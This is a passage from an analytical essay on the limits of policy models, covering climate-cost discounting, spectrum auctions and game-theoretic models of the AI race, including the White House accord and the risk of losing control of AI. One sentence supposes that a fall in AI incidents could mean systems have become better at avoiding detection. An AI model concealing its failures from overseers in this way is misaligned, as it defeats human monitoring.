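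In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), Pindyck compares the results of the economists William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern. Nordhaus found that emission cuts should start small, which implies a social cost of carbon of about $20 per ton or less. Stern, who led a review for the British government, called for immediate and drastic cuts, which Pindyck takes to imply a cost above $200. The review's summary, as published by the news site Scoop, gives a figure of at least $85, still more than four times Nordhaus's.

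Much of the gap comes from the discount rate R, which determines how much a future loss counts today. In the simplest version,

R = δ + ηg.

Here δ is the rate at which later generations' wellbeing counts for less simply because it comes later, and g is the growth rate of consumption. η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, as γ does in Jones's model of AI and extinction. Nordhaus chose δ = 1.5 percent and η = 2 to match market data, which gives a discount rate of 5.5 percent if consumption grows by 2 percent a year. Stern set η at 1 and δ at 0.1 percent, because he thought the chance of human extinction was the only good reason to give later generations less weight. His preferred discount rate was 1.4 percent, according to *Debating Climate Economics* (2019). The table below shows what $1,000 of future damage is worth today at these rates and at 3 percent.

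| When the damage occurs | 1.4% (Stern) | 3% | 5.5% (Nordhaus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | $870 | $744 | $585 |
| In 50 years | $499 | $228 | $69 |
| In 100 years | $249 | $52 | $5 |

Compared with Nordhaus's discount rate, Stern's gives a present value about 1.5 times as high for damage ten years away and about 50 times as high for damage a century away.

Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, argued that most of the review's conclusions came from its near-zero time discount rate, δ. In one of the review's scenarios, climate change costs 2.9 percent of world output in 2100 and 13.8 percent in 2200. The review converts this into the equivalent of losing 14.4 percent of consumption every year from now on, because its method gives so much weight to the centuries after 2200. Nordhaus nevertheless called the review's results "fundamentally correct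 in sign if not in size".

Pindyck considers the damage function, which converts warming into lost income, an even weaker part of these models. Modellers usually choose one that gives losses of a few percent of income for up to 4°C of warming. He says modellers made these functions up without theory or data, and that the evidence cited for them is partly circular. For instance, Nordhaus cited a finding by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that 4°C of warming could cost 1 to 5 percent of world income, but the IPCC had taken that range from a survey of similar models.

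This matters most for extreme warming. Suppose one damage function rises with the square of the temperature increase and another with its fourth power, and both give a loss of 4 percent at 4°C. At 2°C, the losses are 1 percent and 0.25 percent, but at 8°C they are 16 percent and 64 percent. Because the difference is small at 2°C, evidence from mild warming would hardly help to choose between the functions. Pindyck therefore thinks the models are of no use for analysing a climate catastrophe, although the possibility of one largely determines how high the carbon price should be.

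An American government working group ran three such models and settled on a discount rate of 3 percent without claiming it was correct. In 2010 it published a central estimate of $21 per ton. Three years later, new versions of the same models gave $33.

Defenders have answered both criticisms. On discounting, Dietz, Hope and Stern (2007) replied that some opponents of strong action accept that climate change will be costly but care little about the future. On the damage function, *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (Pindyck, 2015) reports the reply that governments need some kind of model, and that modellers can allow for their ignorance by giving the uncertain parameters probability distributions. A government cannot set a carbon price without some view of the damage, and a model at least makes that view explicit. But nobody has evidence for the probabilities either, so the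 distributions would also be guesses.

The dispute over discounting may also matter less than it first seemed. Nordhaus listed the discount rate among the open questions in *Integrated Economic and Climate Modeling* (2011). According to The New York Review of Books, he was later surprised to find that the discount rate made little difference to the best policy and only slightly changed how much warming to accept. This doesn't settle the carbon price, because two policies can lead to similar temperatures but require very different emissions cuts today.

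Pindyck compares climate policy to insurance and does not conclude that governments should wait. He mentions the argument for starting with a tax of $21 or $33 and adjusting it later. He would replace the large models with plausible estimates from economists and climate scientists of how likely a catastrophe is and how large it could be. Cold War analysts did something similar for nuclear war, for which they also had no data, and he thinks their work helped show the value of arms control agreements.

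### Conditions for reliable guidance

The three cases differ in ways that probably affected how useful the models were, though three cases are too few to establish a general rule. The table below compares them with competition over advanced AI.

| | Enforceable rules | Repeated feedback | Measurable inputs | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spectrum auctions** | Yes, the FCC could penalise bidders | Laboratory tests and seven auctions | Mostly, but bidders' valuations were secret | A single auction |
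| **COVID-19** | Partly, since people could ignore guidance | New figures on deaths and hospital cases | Many, within weeks | Months |
| **Climate** | Within countries, but hardly between them | Little on severe warming | Emissions, but not damage from severe warming | 50 to 200 years |
| **Advanced AI** | Within countries, but hardly between them | Incidents and tests, but no catastrophes | Computing power, but not the hazard | Months or years, with effects that may be permanent |

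Feedback seems to have mattered most. New Zealand's auction also had enforceable rules and a short horizon, but it still failed. The FCC could learn from that failure and spent months testing its own design.

The auction models were more useful because the FCC could set and enforce many of the payoffs. For example, it could raise the penalty if bidders withdrew too often. A government has similar power over AI companies in its own territory. But no authority can change the payoffs in RAND's game between the United States and China, so the advice from that model depends on what each government actually wants.

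Feedback on AI is frequent but incomplete. Companies learn from accidents, as the pauses of 2026 suggest, but AI incidents are different from the catastrophe in a race model. A year with few incidents might mean that systems are safe or that the systems have become better at avoiding detection. During the pandemic, by contrast, officials observed deaths from the virus, which were what the model was meant to predict.

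The inputs to race models resemble those in climate economics. Researchers can measure spending on computing power, as they can measure emissions. But economists know little about the damage 8°C of warming would cause, and researchers know just as little about the hazard from AI systems more capable than today's.

Race models have a much shorter horizon than climate models, which makes the discount rate less important. At Gan's rate of 0.25 percent a month, discounting over even the 69 months under a common rule reduces the value of the prize by only 16 percent. Discounting would matter more if the model also counted the losses of later generations. A short horizon helped the FCC partly because it could apply what it learned from one auction to the next. If there is only one race to advanced AI, a short horizon mainly leaves less time to correct mistakes.

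A government could still create the FCC's conditions for a narrower decision, such as how to ration permits for very large training runs. It could pay participants to trade permits using the real software, reward some of them for finding ways to cheat, and revise the rules before each new round of permits. These tests could show which rules allocate permits well, but not how many permits to issue, because that depends on how hazardous the runs are.

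## What a model can justify in AI policy

A race model can support some claims about policy with only a correct proof, while others also need evidence about companies and governments, or a judgment about whose losses count. The table below orders six kinds of claim by how much they need beyond the model.

| Claim | What it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A result follows from stated assumptions | Correct mathematics or code | In RAND's game, accelerating is always the better choice if g is larger than c |
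| A mechanism is possible | Assumptions that could all hold together in the real world | Safer technology can lead to more disasters, because states use it sooner |
| A policy pushes in a given direction | Evidence that the mechanism operates in this case and that nothing stronger works against it | Merging AI companies would reduce the danger |
| An effect has a given size | Measured inputs and a tested model | If one of three laboratories nearly stops capability research, the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent |
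| An event will happen | Knowledge of whatever else could change the outcome, or a record of correct forecasts | The White House accord will not slow the race |
| A government should adopt a policy | A comparison with the alternatives and a judgment about whose interests count | The government should impose a common rule on research |

The claim about RAND's game is true regardless of anyone's views on AI, unless the algebra contains an error. Longer models are harder to check. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, then checked the output and published a browser version of the model.

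*Safety Not Guaranteed* shows that safer technology does not always lower the risk. One example is enough to establish this, even if it resembles no real race. Predicting the effect of a merger takes more evidence. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing an industry among fewer firms lowers the risk, but in the Oxford model, having fewer teams can raise it if each team knows only its own capability. To predict a merger's effect, a regulator would therefore have to find out what AI companies know about each other.

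A model can show whether a policy lowers risk much more clearly than it can show by how much. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a regulator moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff period. This lowers the risk of catastrophe to 51 percent if the risk at full speed is 75 percent, and to 14 percent if it is 25 percent. Cumulative hazard falls by almost half in both cases, so the proportional effect looks steadier than the drop in percentage points. But the proportional effect also depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

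Even with an accurate estimate of the risk, a government deciding whether to impose a common rule would have to weigh what customers lose by waiting for better AI, which Gan leaves out of the laboratories' payoffs. Competition law is another obstacle, since rivals would be agreeing on how fast to improve their products. Gan thinks the model supports treating agreements on research pace differently from agreements on prices, but does not prove that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

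A government can act without establishing every claim in the table. For example, it can require audits without forecasting anything, because they probably reduce the risk and cost little.

### Whether an unrealistic model can explain a real race

Philosophers and economists disagree about how much such simplified models can explain. The economist Robert Sugden defended them in *Credible Worlds* (2000). A main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people on a grid move if too few of their neighbours are like them. Sharp segregation can result even if everyone would accept a mixed neighbourhood. No city looks like the grid, but Sugden argues that the model describes an imaginary world that could be real, much as a good novel does. Someone who sees the same pattern in actual cities then has some reason to suspect the same cause, and that reason is stronger if the imaginary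 world is more credible.

In *Why Model?* (2008), Joshua Epstein, a pioneer of agent-based modelling, listed sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model. They include explaining events, guiding data collection and revealing trade-offs. He points out that plate tectonics explains earthquakes, although geologists can't use it to predict when one will strike. He also argues that anyone who imagines how a policy will turn out is already using a model, but one whose assumptions nobody else can inspect.

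Robert Northcott and Anna Alexandrova are much more sceptical in *Prisoner's Dilemma Doesn't Explain Much* (2015). They argue that an explanation must identify what actually caused an event, which requires evidence from the case. They discuss the informal truces between opposing soldiers in First World War trenches, which Robert Axelrod had explained as cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In their view, the historian Tony Ashworth's detailed research on the soldiers explains the truces, and the game adds little. Epstein's example of earthquakes does not really answer their objection, because geologists have independent evidence that the plates move.

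Tan's *The Suicide Region* tries to explain why the United States and China are investing faster in AI while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. Tan's game shows how fear of a rival's launch could produce this behaviour. To show that it did, Tan would need evidence that the two governments have this fear. They might instead be investing because AI is profitable, or because officials take the danger less seriously than they say.

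The best reply to Northcott and Alexandrova is that researchers can use a game to work out which evidence to look for. Demis Hassabis has said that he would probably favour a pause if every competitor paused too. His remark fits both a coordination game and a prisoner's dilemma, because players in both prefer mutual restraint to a race. The two games differ in whether a company would secretly speed up while its rivals kept to the pause. Someone who had never written down the payoffs might not think to ask about this, although the answer decides whether reassurance could be enough.

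According to this reply, a model can be useful before the evidence is in but cannot replace it. Northcott and Alexandrova could accept that much, since they credit game theory with suggesting auction rules that experimenters then tested.

### The White House accord

Gan applies the racing model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia each agreed to set up internal controls on their models, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. They will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

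Gan concludes that, in the model, the accord will not slow the race. Even without a model, reading the accord is enough to see that a company could comply fully and still develop at full speed. But that doesn't show that companies will do so. An auditor might find a fault that takes months to fix, or a board committee might refuse to approve a training run. Regular meetings might also give rivals enough confidence in each other to slow down.

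The model excludes these possibilities by assumption. Each laboratory picks one research share and keeps it, so it cannot change course after a bad audit or when a rival slows down. Its gain from finishing early depends on the discount rate, the prize and how strongly the market rewards speed. Gan assumes that the accord changes none of these, so the laboratories choose the same research share with the accord as without it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, outside evaluators can help firms keep to a slower pace, but only if each firm learns what the other is doing. The accord does not require companies to publish audit results, so it might achieve little in their model too.

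Gan also asks what would happen if audits led every laboratory to put more of its computing power into safety.

| Safety share | Research share in the race | Risk in the race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

With a 25 percent safety share, safety knowledge grows about 1.6 times as fast as before. If the laboratories kept their research share at 50 percent, the risk under the formulas would be about 46 percent. But the laboratories respond to the greater safety by speeding up, which leaves the risk at 53.6 percent.

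These figures measure how much a large increase in safety work could achieve in the model. They don't predict what the accord will achieve, because the accord sets no safety share. They also depend on the model's odd assumption that customers bring laboratories no income during the race. A laboratory can therefore spend 25 percent on safety and 75 percent on research, leaving nothing for its customers. A real company that did this would lose its revenue, so it would probably speed up less.

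The model gives a reason to doubt that the accord would slow the race. If the commercial rewards for speed stay as they are, anyone who expects the race to slow under the accord has to explain what else would slow it. The same applies to a law that made the four steps compulsory but left each company free to choose its speed. A minister who repeated the conclusion without the words "in the model" would be making a forecast, which needs evidence about the audits and meetings that the model leaves out.

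### RAND's claim to neutrality

Abraham and colleagues call their game "mathematically neutral" and offer it as an objective way for policymakers to discuss the race. This is fair in one respect, since readers can put in their own numbers for the rewards and the danger, whether they think AGI is fairly safe or expect a disaster.

The choice of which symbols to include can bias the result, however. As the earlier extension of the game showed, leaving out the danger that a second racer adds makes caution look less attractive. Applying the cost c only when a country accelerates makes caution look more attractive, because it leaves out the danger of careful development. A reader who thinks that accelerated AGI carries a danger of 15, and therefore sets c to 15, gets a coordination game when g is 12. But if careful development carries a danger of 5, haste adds only 10, and the game is a prisoner's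 dilemma. The game also assumes that exactly one of the countries will develop AGI, so they cannot decide against building it.

Abraham and colleagues list many of their assumptions as limitations, and changing some of them would change the advice. For example, they say a country might gain more by copying AGI than by inventing it. If first place is worth 50, second place 60 and x is 0.3, then g is −2, and each country does better by holding back, regardless of what the other does. They also note that minor accidents during hasty development could provoke a public backlash that slows a country down, that one country could push more of the harm onto others, and that two governments might judge the same information differently.

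According to the preface, "incentives will continue to be aligned with accelerated development" until countries find ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks. This is a prediction about real governments, and the algebra cannot provide evidence for it. The model is better described as "transparent" than "neutral", because readers can see its assumptions and change the ones they reject.

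### How model results become findings

Many policymakers probably learn about a model from a news article. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* uses the words "new study finds" in its headline to describe a working paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Many readers will think the researchers observed AI companies, but the paper's abstract reads "We study a model."

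The article is more careful than its headline. It explains that the researchers developed a model and gives two of the assumptions. But it describes new firms entering the market without mentioning the fixed pool of resources, the assumption that matters most for competition policy. The policy conclusions also sound firmer in the article, which says the paper "finds merit in publicly supported AI development", than in the abstract, which says measures such as a cautious public project "can improve welfare in some environments".

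The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, published the original article, so journalists are not to blame for this wording. Dziuda says without conditions that more firms make the race riskier. The abstract ends by saying that the results "show that AGI risk depends" partly on market structure, with no reminder that this is risk in a model.

Han and colleagues went further in an article for The Conversation about their evolutionary race game. They wrote that they ran their simulation hundreds of times "to predict how real-world AI races might pan out", and that competitors who ignored safety "always won" the short races. In the paper, they find that the risk of disaster affects both whether unsafe play spreads in a short race and whether regulation helps developers. They leave this out of the article and advise regulators to concentrate on the races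 that will end soonest. In a short race with a low risk of disaster, that advice would leave developers worse off by the paper's own measure. In their later paper on social physics, Han and colleagues call for closer links between such models and behavioural experiments and data.

Commentators can also apply a model to a policy that it does not include. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express), a columnist uses *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to criticise Amodei's call for pacing, which includes limits on China's access to chips. The columnist says the model's "own finding" is that a trailing country stops racing when it fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips.

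The model's formula partly supports this. If the American lead grew from 0.3 to 0.5, China would be slightly less willing to pause. It would do so only if losing control were at least 4.1 times as bad as a safe win is good, up from 3.9 times. But the model does not include chips, and a country with too few of them might be unable to race even if it wanted to.

### Whether race language encourages racing

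The same columnist argues that political language affects the race. In the model, Donald Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins would set the winner's advantage, W, to its maximum of 1. Two evenly matched states with that belief would each pause alongside a pausing rival only if losing control were at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If they put W at 0.5, that threshold would fall to 0.3 times. This shows why beliefs about winning matter, but not that a speech changes them.

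Language could also change what rivals expect of each other. In RAND's coordination game with c = 15, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 80 percent likely to hold back too. Speeches that lowered this estimate from 85 to 75 percent could start a race without changing any payoff. The same speeches would make no difference in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

Experiments suggest that a game's name can change how people play it. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had people play the same prisoner's dilemma under two names. About two thirds cooperated at first in the "Community Game", compared with about one third in the "Wall Street Game". In *Social Framing Effects* (2012), Tore Ellingsen and colleagues found that a similar change of name mattered when both players chose at the same time, but not when one saw the other's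 choice first. This suggests that names work mainly by changing what players expect each other to do, so calling AI development a race should matter less between rivals who can observe each other. The participants played for small sums, and the results may not carry over to governments.

Politicians and companies often cite the AI race as a reason not to slow down. Business Standard's *The canary in the AI coal mine* describes the fear of losing ground to China as American technology firms' main argument against regulation. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, says that an arms race is the usual answer when people ask why companies are still building superintelligence. The post also cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly, so the race argument has not persuaded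 most Americans that AI should advance faster.

The language of a race can also support restraint. *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (Ferguson, 2026) compares AI to nuclear weapons to call for arms control. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) uses race language to describe a company's appeal for a slower pace. AI companies would compete for customers and investors even if nobody called it a race.

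The evidence is therefore too weak to conclude that describing AI development as a race has caused the race. But such language is easy to avoid, and presenting a coordination game to ministers as "the AI race" may encourage the expectations that lead to the worse equilibrium.

### Questions for a policymaker

Andrea Saltelli and colleagues published the manifesto *Five Ways to Ensure That Models Serve Society* in *Nature* in 2020. They ask modellers to examine their assumptions, avoid needless complexity, match a model to its purpose, consider the consequences of publishing numbers and admit what they do not know.

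A model of a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada had 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters. Regulators wanted it to predict the site's safety over a million years. But estimates of how long water would take to seep down to the waste differed by a factor of a thousand, which made the rest of the model's detail irrelevant.

A policymaker could put this advice into practice by asking the following questions about a race model.

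1. Is the claim that something could happen, that a policy would help, or that an event will happen? What evidence from outside the model supports it?
2. Which assumptions would reverse the advice if they were wrong? A list of limits is much more useful if it also gives the direction in which each one would change the result.
3. Which input matters most, and has anyone measured it? If the hazard is a guess, a more detailed account of the chip market will not make the risk estimate reliable.
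4. Who chose the options, and whose losses count? A model of two governments or three companies may leave out everyone else who would suffer in a disaster.
5. What will people do once the number is public? If regulators required a 25 percent safety share, companies might relabel ordinary product testing as safety research.
6. Does the question have a numerical answer at all? Saltelli and colleagues want experts to be willing to say when it does not.
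7. What would make the modeller withdraw the conclusion? For the claim that the White House accord will not slow the race, it could be a lasting fall in the signatories' research shares that began with the audits and had no other obvious cause.
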